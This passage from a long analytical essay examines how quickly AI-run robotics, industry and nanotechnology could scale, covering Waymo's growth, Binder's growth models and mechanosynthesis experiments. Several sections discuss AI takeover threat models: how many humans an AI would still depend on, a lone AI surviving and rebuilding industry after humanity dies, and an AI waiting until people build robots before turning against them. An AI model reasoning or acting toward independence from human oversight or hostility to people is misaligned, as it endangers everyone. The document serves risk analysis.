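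Human bodies are hard for robots to match because they work for decades in all sorts of conditions and heal their own cuts. Hands are a particular weakness of robots. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. The usual robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s.

Cotra asked Lee whether he would trust a trend if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but said that reliability doesn't improve predictably. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

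Frequent breakdowns would matter less if robots could repair each other. If each robot failed once a week and another needed eight hours to fix it, repairs would take up about 5% of the robots' time, which is tolerable. But replacing a motor inside an elbow is the kind of fiddly work that robots do badly. As long as people do the repairs, every new batch of robots needs more human mechanics.

### How quickly Waymo has grown

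Self-driving cars show how long it can take to go from one working machine to many. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls hearing a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Waymo served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten by the end of 2026. By mid-2026 it had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

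The service still depends on three groups of people, by Brooks's count: agents who talk to passengers, staff who can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers have left open. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. On 4 July its cars caused hours-long traffic jams across the north side of San Francisco as crowds arrived to watch fireworks. Brooks still believes Waymo will reach its ten cities in 2026, but doesn't see how it could get from there to 50 in 2027.

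The history of self-driving cars is fair evidence against the expectation that robots will spread as fast as software. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) notes that robots are physical objects, however large the demand for them. But public roads are an unusually hard place to start, because the cars share them with strangers and a mistake can kill someone. Robots in a fenced-off factory would avoid much of that difficulty. Doubling the number of cities with self-driving cars in a year is also quick by most standards. Progress was slow in the decades before 2025, which were spent mainly on control, the area where AI is now improving fastest.

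### The last few tasks

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire a person for the rest. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it can do most of the work if someone puts a box of parts next to it. The remaining tasks are scattered around the world. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable or crawl under a house to connect one, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be there.

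Binder thinks leftover tasks like these would do little to slow growth. Suppose 1,000 people do all the work in a town, and robots take over 19 out of every 20 tasks. The old level of output then needs only 50 people. If the other 950 move into the remaining tasks, output can rise twentyfold before labour runs short, and by then AI may have learned those tasks too. The calculation assumes that people can retrain and move to where the work is. Lee's examples make that doubtful, but even a fraction of that increase would be extraordinary.

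Binder and Lee could both be right, because they are answering different questions. In Binder's town, output grows rapidly while the town still depends on people. If all the people disappeared, one task in 20 would go undone and production might stop, so the town hasn't reached adequacy by Cotra's definition. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way years before AI became self-sufficient. A scenario that treats the two as one event leaves out a period in which industry is growing explosively and people could still stop it.

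The number of people AI would still need during that period matters for safety. Tens of millions of workers can refuse to cooperate, and it would be hard to coerce them all in secret, but a few hundred might include enough volunteers or frightened people to keep the machines running. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She asked Lee whether the number could fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing everything else. He said no, because there are too many odd jobs in too many places. But he thought an AI could run a whole society through willing people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them affordably, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

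Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the odd jobs. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing all at once from very broad training. She thinks robots could learn physical work the same way. Lee would watch the number, price and reliability of humanoid robots, since specialised machines will always leave something for people to do. Cotra would count any kind of automation in chip factories and power stations as progress. She wants someone to map the whole chain and record how many people each part still needs.

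### What chip workers know

Chip factories are the hardest part of this chain to automate, and AI can't expand for long without them. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories going again, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

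Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this tacit knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that AI may become good enough at learning that it can start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by trial and error. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said that chip companies in America already struggle to find trained staff. Lee wasn't sure that replacing workers would make a factory much faster, but he agreed that more factories would be very profitable. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make.

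Lee's example describes a sudden takeover well but doesn't fit gradual automation. A company that brings robots into a chip factory still has its engineers, who can correct the robots for years. If an AI got rid of people early, it would lose that help while it still needed it. The order of events therefore affects how hard the step is, because the longer AI works alongside people in the factories, the less it has to rediscover.

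Even so, training may not cover the most important cases. Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and keep people for when something goes wrong. A fault that occurs once a year on one machine leaves very few examples to learn from. Solving problems like that would depend mostly on Cotra's second answer, which requires AI that learns from much less experience than today's models do. This is one physical step that a long lead in AI research could shorten.

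### How little could an AI survive on?

Cotra and Lee discuss an AI civilisation of reasonable size, with millions of robots. An AI that only had to survive might need far less.

Suppose everyone on Earth died and left behind one AI as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The optimistic case for the AI is that it could scavenge. Houses and data centres are full of chips, and each chip could run another copy of the AI if connected to a solar panel. Solar panels last about 30 years, and chips can last for decades with maintenance. One robot could repair the other, and the two could build more from spare parts.

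In time, the AI could rebuild the chip industry in a much simpler form. Chipmakers print their most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines ever made. Electron beams can draw even finer patterns with simpler equipment, but so slowly that no company could make a profit that way. An AI with no competitors and no deadline could make up for the slow speed by filling square kilometres of warehouses with electron-beam machines.

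The main objection is that everything in this story comes from an industrial system that would stop without people. Power grids would fail within days or weeks. Robots would wear out, and no one would be making spare parts. This is probably fatal for an AI that needs a data centre but matters much less for one that can run on a few chips with its own solar panels, so a lot depends on how much hardware a very capable AI needs. Today's leading models run on many chips linked together.

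The robots are the weaker part of the plan. With only two, a single fault that neither can repair would halve the workforce, and robots that struggle with a light bulb couldn't build another robot from scrap. Starting with thousands of robots spread around the world would make survival much more likely. There would also eventually be nothing left to scavenge, so the AI wouldn't be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense until it could make new chips.

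An AI that was confident it could rebuild industry from scraps could turn against people long before automated industry existed. A less confident AI would have good reason to wait while people built the robots for it, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*.

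## How fast could automated industry double in size?

A company that builds a second car factory today also needs a second workforce, which no one can manufacture. In an industrial explosion, factories could make robot workers as well as the machines they use. Davidson and Hadshar, in their 2025 note for Forethought, measure the speed of an industrial explosion by how long the world's stock of robots and other machines that do physical work takes to double. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think the first doubling after full automation might take about a year.

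### A late and slow start

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion, because cognitive work is easier to automate than physical work. They also expect it to be slower at first, partly because AI improves faster than robots do. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, so what a dollar of AI can do doubles every eight months or less. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency.

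The gap between AI and robotics widens because software can be copied faster than robots can be built. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI soon after training it, but making millions of humanoid robots would take years, even after the design was perfected. In the meantime, AI could raise output by directing human workers.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

Both of Davidson and Hadshar's calculations assume that AI can control machines as well as people control their own bodies, and that the machines are no better than today's. One calculation compares what a factory is worth with what it makes:

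doubling time = value of the factory's buildings and machines / value the factory adds in a year

A factory worth $1 billion that adds $500 million of value a year could pay for a second factory in two years. In 2022, the buildings and machines in American manufacturing were worth about 2.1 times the value the sector added that year, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Superhuman managers could get more out of the same machines, which Davidson and Hadshar guess would make doubling two to four times as fast, cutting the time to between six months and a year. This calculation ignores the cost of labour, but they expect the extra output from running factories day and night to outweigh it.

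The figure of 2.1 years is right only if every new factory sits idle until the whole stock has doubled. If new factories start producing straight away, the stock grows at a rate of 1/2.1, or about 48%, a year and doubles in 17 months. But the ratio covers only manufacturing. An economy that doubles its factories also has to double its mines, power stations and railways, which could take longer.

The other calculation starts from a single humanoid robot:

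doubling time = cost of building the robot / value of its work in a year

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night puts in three times the hours, and with good direction it might get twice as much done per hour. Its work would then be worth about $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make, so one that cost $100,000 would pay for its own construction in five months.

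Davidson and Hadshar don't think the number of robots could double that fast. A robot's price today includes only a small part of its factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double every year, the owner has to recover the cost in one year, so the factory adds ten times as much to the cost of each robot. Building factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive, and may be impossible. These problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of two years, so they raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to a year or less, because as much as half the cost of a robot may pay for human cognitive work that AI could do very cheaply.

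The agreement between the two methods is weak evidence, since both depend on guesses about how much better AI would run things. Davidson and Hadshar give less weight to the calculation about humanoids, and their appendix ends with a longer estimate of "a few years" for the real world. They point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. But each was a small industry that could draw workers, steel and electricity from a much larger economy, and an industrial explosion has to double that larger economy too.

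### Does a superintelligence learn more from each robot?

If robots never improved, their doubling time would stay the same. But most products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. An experience curve describes this as a regular fall in cost each time cumulative production doubles. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can produce twice as many, and the robot population grows twice as fast.

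Nobody has reliable data on the experience curve for robots, so Davidson and Hadshar collected figures from other industries.

| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest, which gives no raw data | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| The whole economy | 3 |
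| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Farming | 2 to 10 |

They conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, as in the whole economy, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots grows about 500-fold in five and a quarter years, instead of the nine years it would take at a constant growth rate.

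If this continued for long enough, the number of robots would double in days or even hours. Fruit flies show that doubling in days is possible, and rats can double their numbers in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, about a billion times as many as factories have ever made, so energy would leave plenty of room for learning. But nobody has tracked an experience curve for robots over anything like a billionfold increase. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that a single type of machine that got cheaper more slowly could hold back all the others.

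A superintelligence might also learn more than human engineers do from each robot it builds. One reader of the note argued that this would make the curve steeper, so that every doubling of production would cut costs further than it does today. A co-author replied that the extra learning would give only a one-time gain. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from every robot, it would know as much after 10 billion robots as people would after 100 billion. From there, halving the cost again would take as many doublings as before. For the curve to stay steeper, the superintelligence's advantage would have to keep growing, from ten times to a thousand times and beyond.

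The reader answered that advantages like this sometimes grow. Engineers who understand the forces involved can build a rope bridge that holds on the first try, while people working by trial and error might need a thousand attempts. Both accepted that the gap could become enormous if human engineers reached a limit and a superintelligence didn't.

This disagreement makes little difference to the early years but matters much more for how fast growth eventually gets. In the example above, a tenfold head start shortens the five and a quarter years to about two and a half, and a curve twice as steep shortens them to about three.

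### Counting the whole supply chain

Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes the mines, steel mills and power stations that the 2025 calculations left out. It uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. According to Binder, the economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

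Binder took the tables for 2017, which divide the economy into 398 industries, and added how many machines and buildings each industry needs and how fast they wear out. If people consume nothing and there is no foreign trade, all output has one of three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

- ***x*** is a list of how much each industry produces in a year.
- ***A*** is a table of the materials and services each industry uses up for every dollar of output.
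- ***D*** is a table of what each industry needs to replace worn-out machines and buildings.
- ***B*** is a table of the machines and buildings each industry must have for every dollar of yearly output.
- ***g*** is the growth rate.

Suppose an economy's only product is machines. It makes 100 a year, uses up 40 as materials and needs another 10 to replace old ones, which leaves 50 for expansion. If it takes 80 machines to produce 100 a year, the economy grows by 50/80, or about 63%, a year and doubles in a little over a year.

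With 398 industries, only one mix of output lets every industry grow at the same rate forever. That rate is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest the economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The rate depends on how many hours the machines run, so Binder calculated it for four cases. "Full production" means that every machine runs throughout its factory's current opening hours. "Emergency" means that every factory runs day and night, as in a war, with normal stops for maintenance. In the last case, the machines never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two cases.

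| Costs included | Current use | Full production | Emergency | No stops | Doubling time at emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
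| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

Each row includes the costs in the rows above it and adds another. The rates are continuous yearly growth rates. The rate of 0.59 is almost exactly the American economy's growth rate from 2033 in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

The result also holds for other rich countries. In less detailed data, their free-labour rate averages 0.54, the same as the American rate in those data. Germany has the lowest rate, 0.39, at which its economy would still double in under two years.

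### What slows the growth

*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that replacing workers with machines costs little. It puts a robot body at $30,000 and assumes that a $425,000 server, including its share of a data centre, can replace over 100 workers. The server estimate is very uncertain because plausible figures for the computing power needed to match a human brain vary by a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and doubling takes 18 months instead of 11. In an article for general readers, Binder wrote that a tenfold cost increase wouldn't affect growth significantly. Growth would still be far faster than today's, but seven extra months per doubling is a significant delay.

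Binder expects worsening metal ores to lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because metal mining is such a small part of the economy. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Each time the copper content halves, miners have to dig up and crush twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. Manufacturers can switch to aluminium for most electrical uses.

Fuel matters much more. Building enough machines for an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining oil. There is plenty of coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. In a fully electric economy, the growth rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, even before counting construction lags. Binder got the main table's figure of 0.70 for that stage by doubling the machinery needed for mining and fuel extraction,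 which was meant to cover the switch to clean energy as well. The separate clean energy calculation suggests that doubling it was not enough. The solar case also includes only four hours of battery storage, which isn't enough to keep factories running all night.

Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, machinery that sits in an unfinished factory for two years could otherwise have grown almost fivefold. The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders install materials gradually. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, or about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so robot crews working day and night could plausibly do better. An average wait of two years for buildings would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49, but the economy would still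 double in 17 months.

Consumption slows growth more than any of these costs. Using a standard economic formula for how much people choose to save, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.32 per year, or a doubling time of a little over two years. Competition could push countries to save more. If two countries start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything, but one of them reinvests only half, the other will be about twice as large as it after two years.

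### The years before the fast growth

The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy is very different.

| Industry | Share of American output today | Share at the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Basic metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
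| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The United States would have to produce about 16 times as large a share of machinery as it does now. Making machine tools also requires machine tools, so a shortage of them slows the production of more. Scenarios often leave out this transition. If industry doubled every year from the day AI could do every job, it would be 16 times as large after four years. In Binder's model, electricity output has only doubled by then.

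A simple formula shows why the first doubling takes so long. Suppose investors put a fixed share of today's output into a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy, and this takes

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *kg*/*s*)

- ***t*** is the time in years.
- ***g*** is the growth rate of the automated sector without new money from outside, which is the von Neumann growth rate.
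- ***k*** is the value of the machines and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output.
- ***s*** is the share of today's output that goes into the automated sector each year.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm.

In the American economy *k* is about 3, and about 13% of output now goes into buildings, equipment and housing, so *s* is about 0.13. With *g* at 0.5, *kg*/*s* is about 11.5. The natural logarithm of 1 + 11.5 is about 2.5, and dividing by 0.5 gives about five years for the first doubling. The automated sector could double in 17 months on its own at this growth rate, but the first doubling takes longer because the sector starts from nothing. If investors put in 1% of output instead of 13%, the first doubling takes ten years, only twice as long.

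Binder also modelled the transition industry by industry, without letting people's consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metal output double within months because they start so small. Electricity takes longest because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment. Electricity output could double in 2.4 years if factories ran day and night and new plants took no time to build. With an average construction lag of half a year and half of all output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. With a lag of a year and 30% saved, the first takes almost seven years.

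Once the economy saves about 70% of its output, more money doesn't help much, because the makers of machinery can't expand any faster. Scrapping or converting existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most, because most of them are in use or of the wrong kind, such as houses. So the wartime conversions that *AI 2027* draws on could help produce the first robots quickly, but would do little for the power supply. A special economic zone could reach the fast growth rate before the rest of the country by buying machine tools and electricity from outside, but only while it is small.

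The length of the transition also depends on the order of events. If companies build more power stations, machine tools and robots before AI can do every job, part of the transition will already be over by then. In *Plan A*, this happens while governments hold superintelligence back. If superintelligence arrives in an economy like today's, the transition has to start with the machinery shortage.

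### How many robots by 2030?

In Binder's model, robots are a small part of the expanding economy, and energy and materials limit growth more than robot production does. Denain and Rivière, in their 2026 study for Epoch AI, estimated that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They doubt that this rate will last, since most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of industrial robot arms is much larger, at about 570,000 a year, but takes eight years to double.

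Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see what a sudden surge in demand could do to production. American production of fighter planes had been growing by 25% a year, but during the Second World War it multiplied by 2.8 each year. In the most comparable cases, the factor by which output grew each year was 1.4 to 2.2 times as large after the shock as before. For established kinds of robot, such as robot arms, a similar surge would mean output doubling every 10 to 16 months.

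The time needed to build new factories would delay the increase. Building one takes six to nine months in China, regardless of cost, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. The scarcest parts are the precision gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and if robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year.

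Denain and Rivière imagined a surge in demand for humanoid robots at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Production above 15 million would need things to go unusually well. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 workers to build them and up to 120,000 people to run them. Those are small numbers for a national economy, so gearboxes and construction time look like more serious limits than labour.

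*AI 2027* reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, about 13 months after Agent-5 arrives. Denain and Rivière consider slightly less than that plausible after three years, but they assume that people run the expansion and that robots don't help build robots. Superintelligence would therefore have to cut about two years from their timeline. Better planning could save some of that time, but in most Western countries even an ordinary new factory would take longer than 13 months to build.

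Binder's model has about 20 million robots at work after four years, which is roughly consistent with Denain and Rivière's estimates. This makes the model's robot numbers more believable, but its 71 industries are too broad to show a shortage of one kind of gearbox or of the most advanced chips.

### Better methods than those of 2017

Binder's main estimate keeps the production methods of 2017, when human labour was expensive and machines had to last for decades. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he adapts those methods to an economy with cheap robots and gets a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

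The most certain gain comes from removing whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Factories could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. With robots as workers, some older methods that use more labour and less machinery would become useful again. A steel mill from 1947 might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it needs far less machinery for each ton of steel. Binder found that the free-labour growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies kept replacing workers with machines.

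These gains rest on less certain evidence than the main estimate. Economists have measured how companies respond to small changes in wages, and Binder applies the results to a fall of more than 90% in the cost of labour. He also doesn't recalculate how fast the new methods would use up resources.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how fast energy production could grow with better technology. The limit is the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. Today's large solar installations take about a year, mostly because their builders design them to last for decades. Panels designed to last one year, with storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, could have a payback time of about ten days. If we also count the factories that make them, the power supply could double in ten days to a month. That requires kinds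 of solar cell that nobody yet produces on a large scale. The whole economy couldn't necessarily double that fast, because robots and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels.

### Possible growth and likely growth

All of Binder's growth rates assume that machines can already do every job industry needs, and his calculation doesn't estimate when full automation will happen. If Timothy B. Lee is right that self-sufficient AI is about 50 years away, the first doubling could be just as distant. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He accepts that they may be right, but considers their prediction a claim about technology rather than economics.

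Binder discussed these results in Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview for Forethought's podcast. Vasco Grilo, who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is. Input-output tables can't resolve this objection, because they record what factories need in order to expand, and governments or owners may decide not to expand them.

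Binder does give separate reasons to expect them to. An automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and a country that banned it would fall behind one that didn't. With a doubling time of a year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Slow adoption would delay growth by a few years, which is small compared with the uncertainty about when capable AI will arrive. Demand would also be plentiful at first, since giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or slightly more than three doublings.

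The argument about competition is the strongest of these, but it shows only that a ban would be hard to maintain. Fast growth also requires the economy to put a large share of its output into machines for several years before most people see much benefit. Binder's model has a planner who knows from the start which industries to expand, whereas real investors would have to guess and would bid against each other for the same scarce machine tools. Four years for the first doubling of electricity is therefore better read as a fast case than as a forecast.

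## Could nanotechnology come before large-scale robot industry?

Binder's growth rates are for an economy of steel mills, machine tools and power stations. An AI with nanotechnology might need very few of these. Molecular machines would assemble products from simple chemicals, a few atoms at a time, and could build copies of themselves in the same way. If a superintelligence could develop such machines within months, it could skip most of the robots and factories in the physical sequence, so a shortage of gearboxes wouldn't hold it back.

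### The order Drexler expected

The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea to a wide audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He started from the ribosome, the part of a living cell that reads genetic instructions and links small molecules into proteins. Drexler expected engineers to design new proteins and use them as the first molecular machines. These would build tougher machines, and eventually an "assembler", a device that holds reactive molecules in position so that they bond exactly where its designer wants. Assemblers could then build more assemblers.

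In this order of events, AI design software would help human engineers plan the machines, but the engineers could build the first assembler without a superintelligence. Assemblers would later build computers so small and fast that an artificial mind could think about a million times as fast as a person.

Drexler worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). The machines would have stiff, diamond-like parts and work in a vacuum. They would make products by mechanosynthesis, pushing reactive molecules together at chosen points to form chemical bonds. Drexler calculated that one device could perform more than a million such operations a second, and that a large system of these devices could build a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

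Mechanosynthesis would need a huge number of devices to make useful amounts of material. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A single device that placed two atoms per operation, at a million operations per second, would need about 800 billion years to build it. Finishing in three hours would take more than two million billion devices. Nobody could make that many one at a time, but a device that copied itself would reach that number after about 51 doublings. Without self-replication, mechanosynthesis could make only tiny amounts of very precise material.

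### Kurzweil's order and Bostrom's preference

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil also put nanotechnology ahead of human-level AI, expecting full nanotechnology in about 2025 and human-level AI in 2029. He thought nanotechnology would help bring about the AI by providing much more powerful computers and microscopic robots that could enter the brain and record how it works. AI companies built today's models without either, using conventional chips and enormous amounts of text, so Kurzweil's date for AI has held up far better than his date for nanotechnology or his reason for putting it first.

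Bostrom preferred that superintelligence come before nanotechnology, because a trustworthy superintelligence would help people handle nanotechnology safely. Nanotechnology would do much less to make superintelligence safe, and by providing faster computers it could leave people less time to prepare.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if people have to manage it without superintelligence, and that superintelligence has a 20% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, civilisation faces both risks, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 80%. This comparison assumes that nothing else changes. If putting nanotechnology first gave researchers decades more to work on AI safety, and that halved the risk from superintelligence,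 the chance would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

### Yudkowsky's chain

Drexler's route begins with human protein engineers. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined an AI doing their decades of work in a very short time. The AI doesn't need its own factory at the start, because it can use laboratories that already make molecules to order.

| Step | Evidence in late 2026 |
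|---|---|
| 1. Predict how a chain of amino acids folds into a protein | Largely shown |
| 2. Design new proteins that work together as a machine | Partly shown: researchers can design proteins that fold as planned or bind to a target, but not a general-purpose builder |
| 3. Order the proteins from a laboratory and have someone mix them | Shown for ordinary research proteins |
| 4. Have the mixture form a programmable builder, such as an artificial ribosome that takes instructions from sound | Undemonstrated: natural ribosomes follow instructions, but they only make proteins |
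| 5. Use the builder to make a second generation of molecular tools, and those to make a third | Undemonstrated |
| 6. Build stiff, strongly bonded structures with atomic precision | Partly shown, with a microscope and on a scale of tens of atoms |
| 7. Have the machines copy themselves and make almost any product | Undemonstrated: cells copy themselves, but make a limited range of things |

Protein structure prediction is the most successful step in the chain so far. Biologists had worked on it for half a century when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved it for single proteins in 2020, years before anything close to superintelligence existed. The other steps may not be as easy, because AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories, and nobody has a similar collection of working artificial ribosomes.

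Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* has a shorter version, in which proteins form a first nanofactory that builds "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. He offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it would probably think of something better. That makes the claim hard to test, because showing that one step fails doesn't rule out other routes.

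In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely less on any particular material. They point out that plants are already solar-powered factories that build themselves largely out of air and water. In their story, the AI works through people and robots for some time before it has molecular machines. This order is closer to the one in *AI 2027* than to the original chain.

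### Fifteen years of theory and ten months on diamond

In 2023 a computational physicist writing as titotal reviewed progress on diamond-like machines. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" doesn't occur in the scientific literature, but scientists had studied diamond mechanosynthesis. The main effort was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. It wanted to build a factory, possibly small enough for a desktop, that would turn natural gas or propane into diamond-like products.

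The group planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis, then build complex structures under computer control, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build the factory. It hoped to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. According to titotal, all its listed publications were theoretical or computational.

One of them shows how hard even the simplest step is. A tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and has to leave it there. The pair bonds readily to the surface but is still bonded to the tool, so the wrong bond may break when the tool pulls away. In this case, the pair would have lower energy if it came away with the tool. In the simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip left the carbon behind in only one of five attempts, and a silicon version never did. Two tools that touched could also fuse, or a tool could pick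 up a stray hydrogen atom and become useless.

A later simulation gave a better result. Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface* reports that the germanium tool succeeded both at room temperature and at about −193°C. Simulating the 200-atom surface took more than 100,000 processor hours, or over 11 years on a single processor. titotal doubted that a tool could reliably leave the pair in the higher-energy position.

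Only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. It spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images. Diamond surfaces are difficult to prepare, and diamond is so hard that a probe damaged on it has to be repaired on a separate metal sample. The team switched to silicon, where it flipped a tiny mechanical switch but didn't deposit any atoms.

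titotal guessed that at the current rate of research nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts had been badly wrong before. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that he expected molecular nanotechnology no later than 2010. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

### Carbon on silicon, 2025 to 2026

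Some of the research had continued out of public view. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a company called Nanofactory Corporation had taken it up by 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017 and later renamed it CBN Nano Technologies. One of the company's scientists explains in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) that it had been filing patent applications instead of publishing journal articles. The company published its first experimental paper in August 2025.

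Freitas and Merkle co-authored two 2026 papers that report the step titotal had described as too hard, though on silicon instead of diamond. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a surface.

Their method turns an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope upside down. Such a microscope usually moves a sharp metal needle over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. The trouble is that nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the needle's tip are arranged. Cowie and colleagues instead scattered tall, identical molecules over a flat piece of silicon and lowered a second, flat-ended piece towards them. Each molecule acts as the needle that makes an image of the upper piece, and it can also carry carbon to it. The procedure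 takes place in a vacuum at −269°C:

1. Hydrogen atoms cover the upper surface and make it unreactive. The researchers remove two of them where they want the carbon to go.
2. They choose an upright molecule and knock off the iodine atom that protects its pair of carbon atoms.
3. They line up the molecule with the gap, switch off the voltage and bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre.
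4. A bond forms between the carbon and the silicon. When the surfaces separate, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the pair settles onto the surface.
5. They check the result with a fresh molecule.

Cowie and colleagues attempted four kinds of placement, with success rates from 84% to 97%. Overall, 327 of 351 attempts (93%) worked. Their largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms, placed in pairs. They also stacked one pair on another to make chains of four carbon atoms. This begins to answer Moriarty's point about building in three dimensions, which the US Department of Energy had also described as an ambitious goal.

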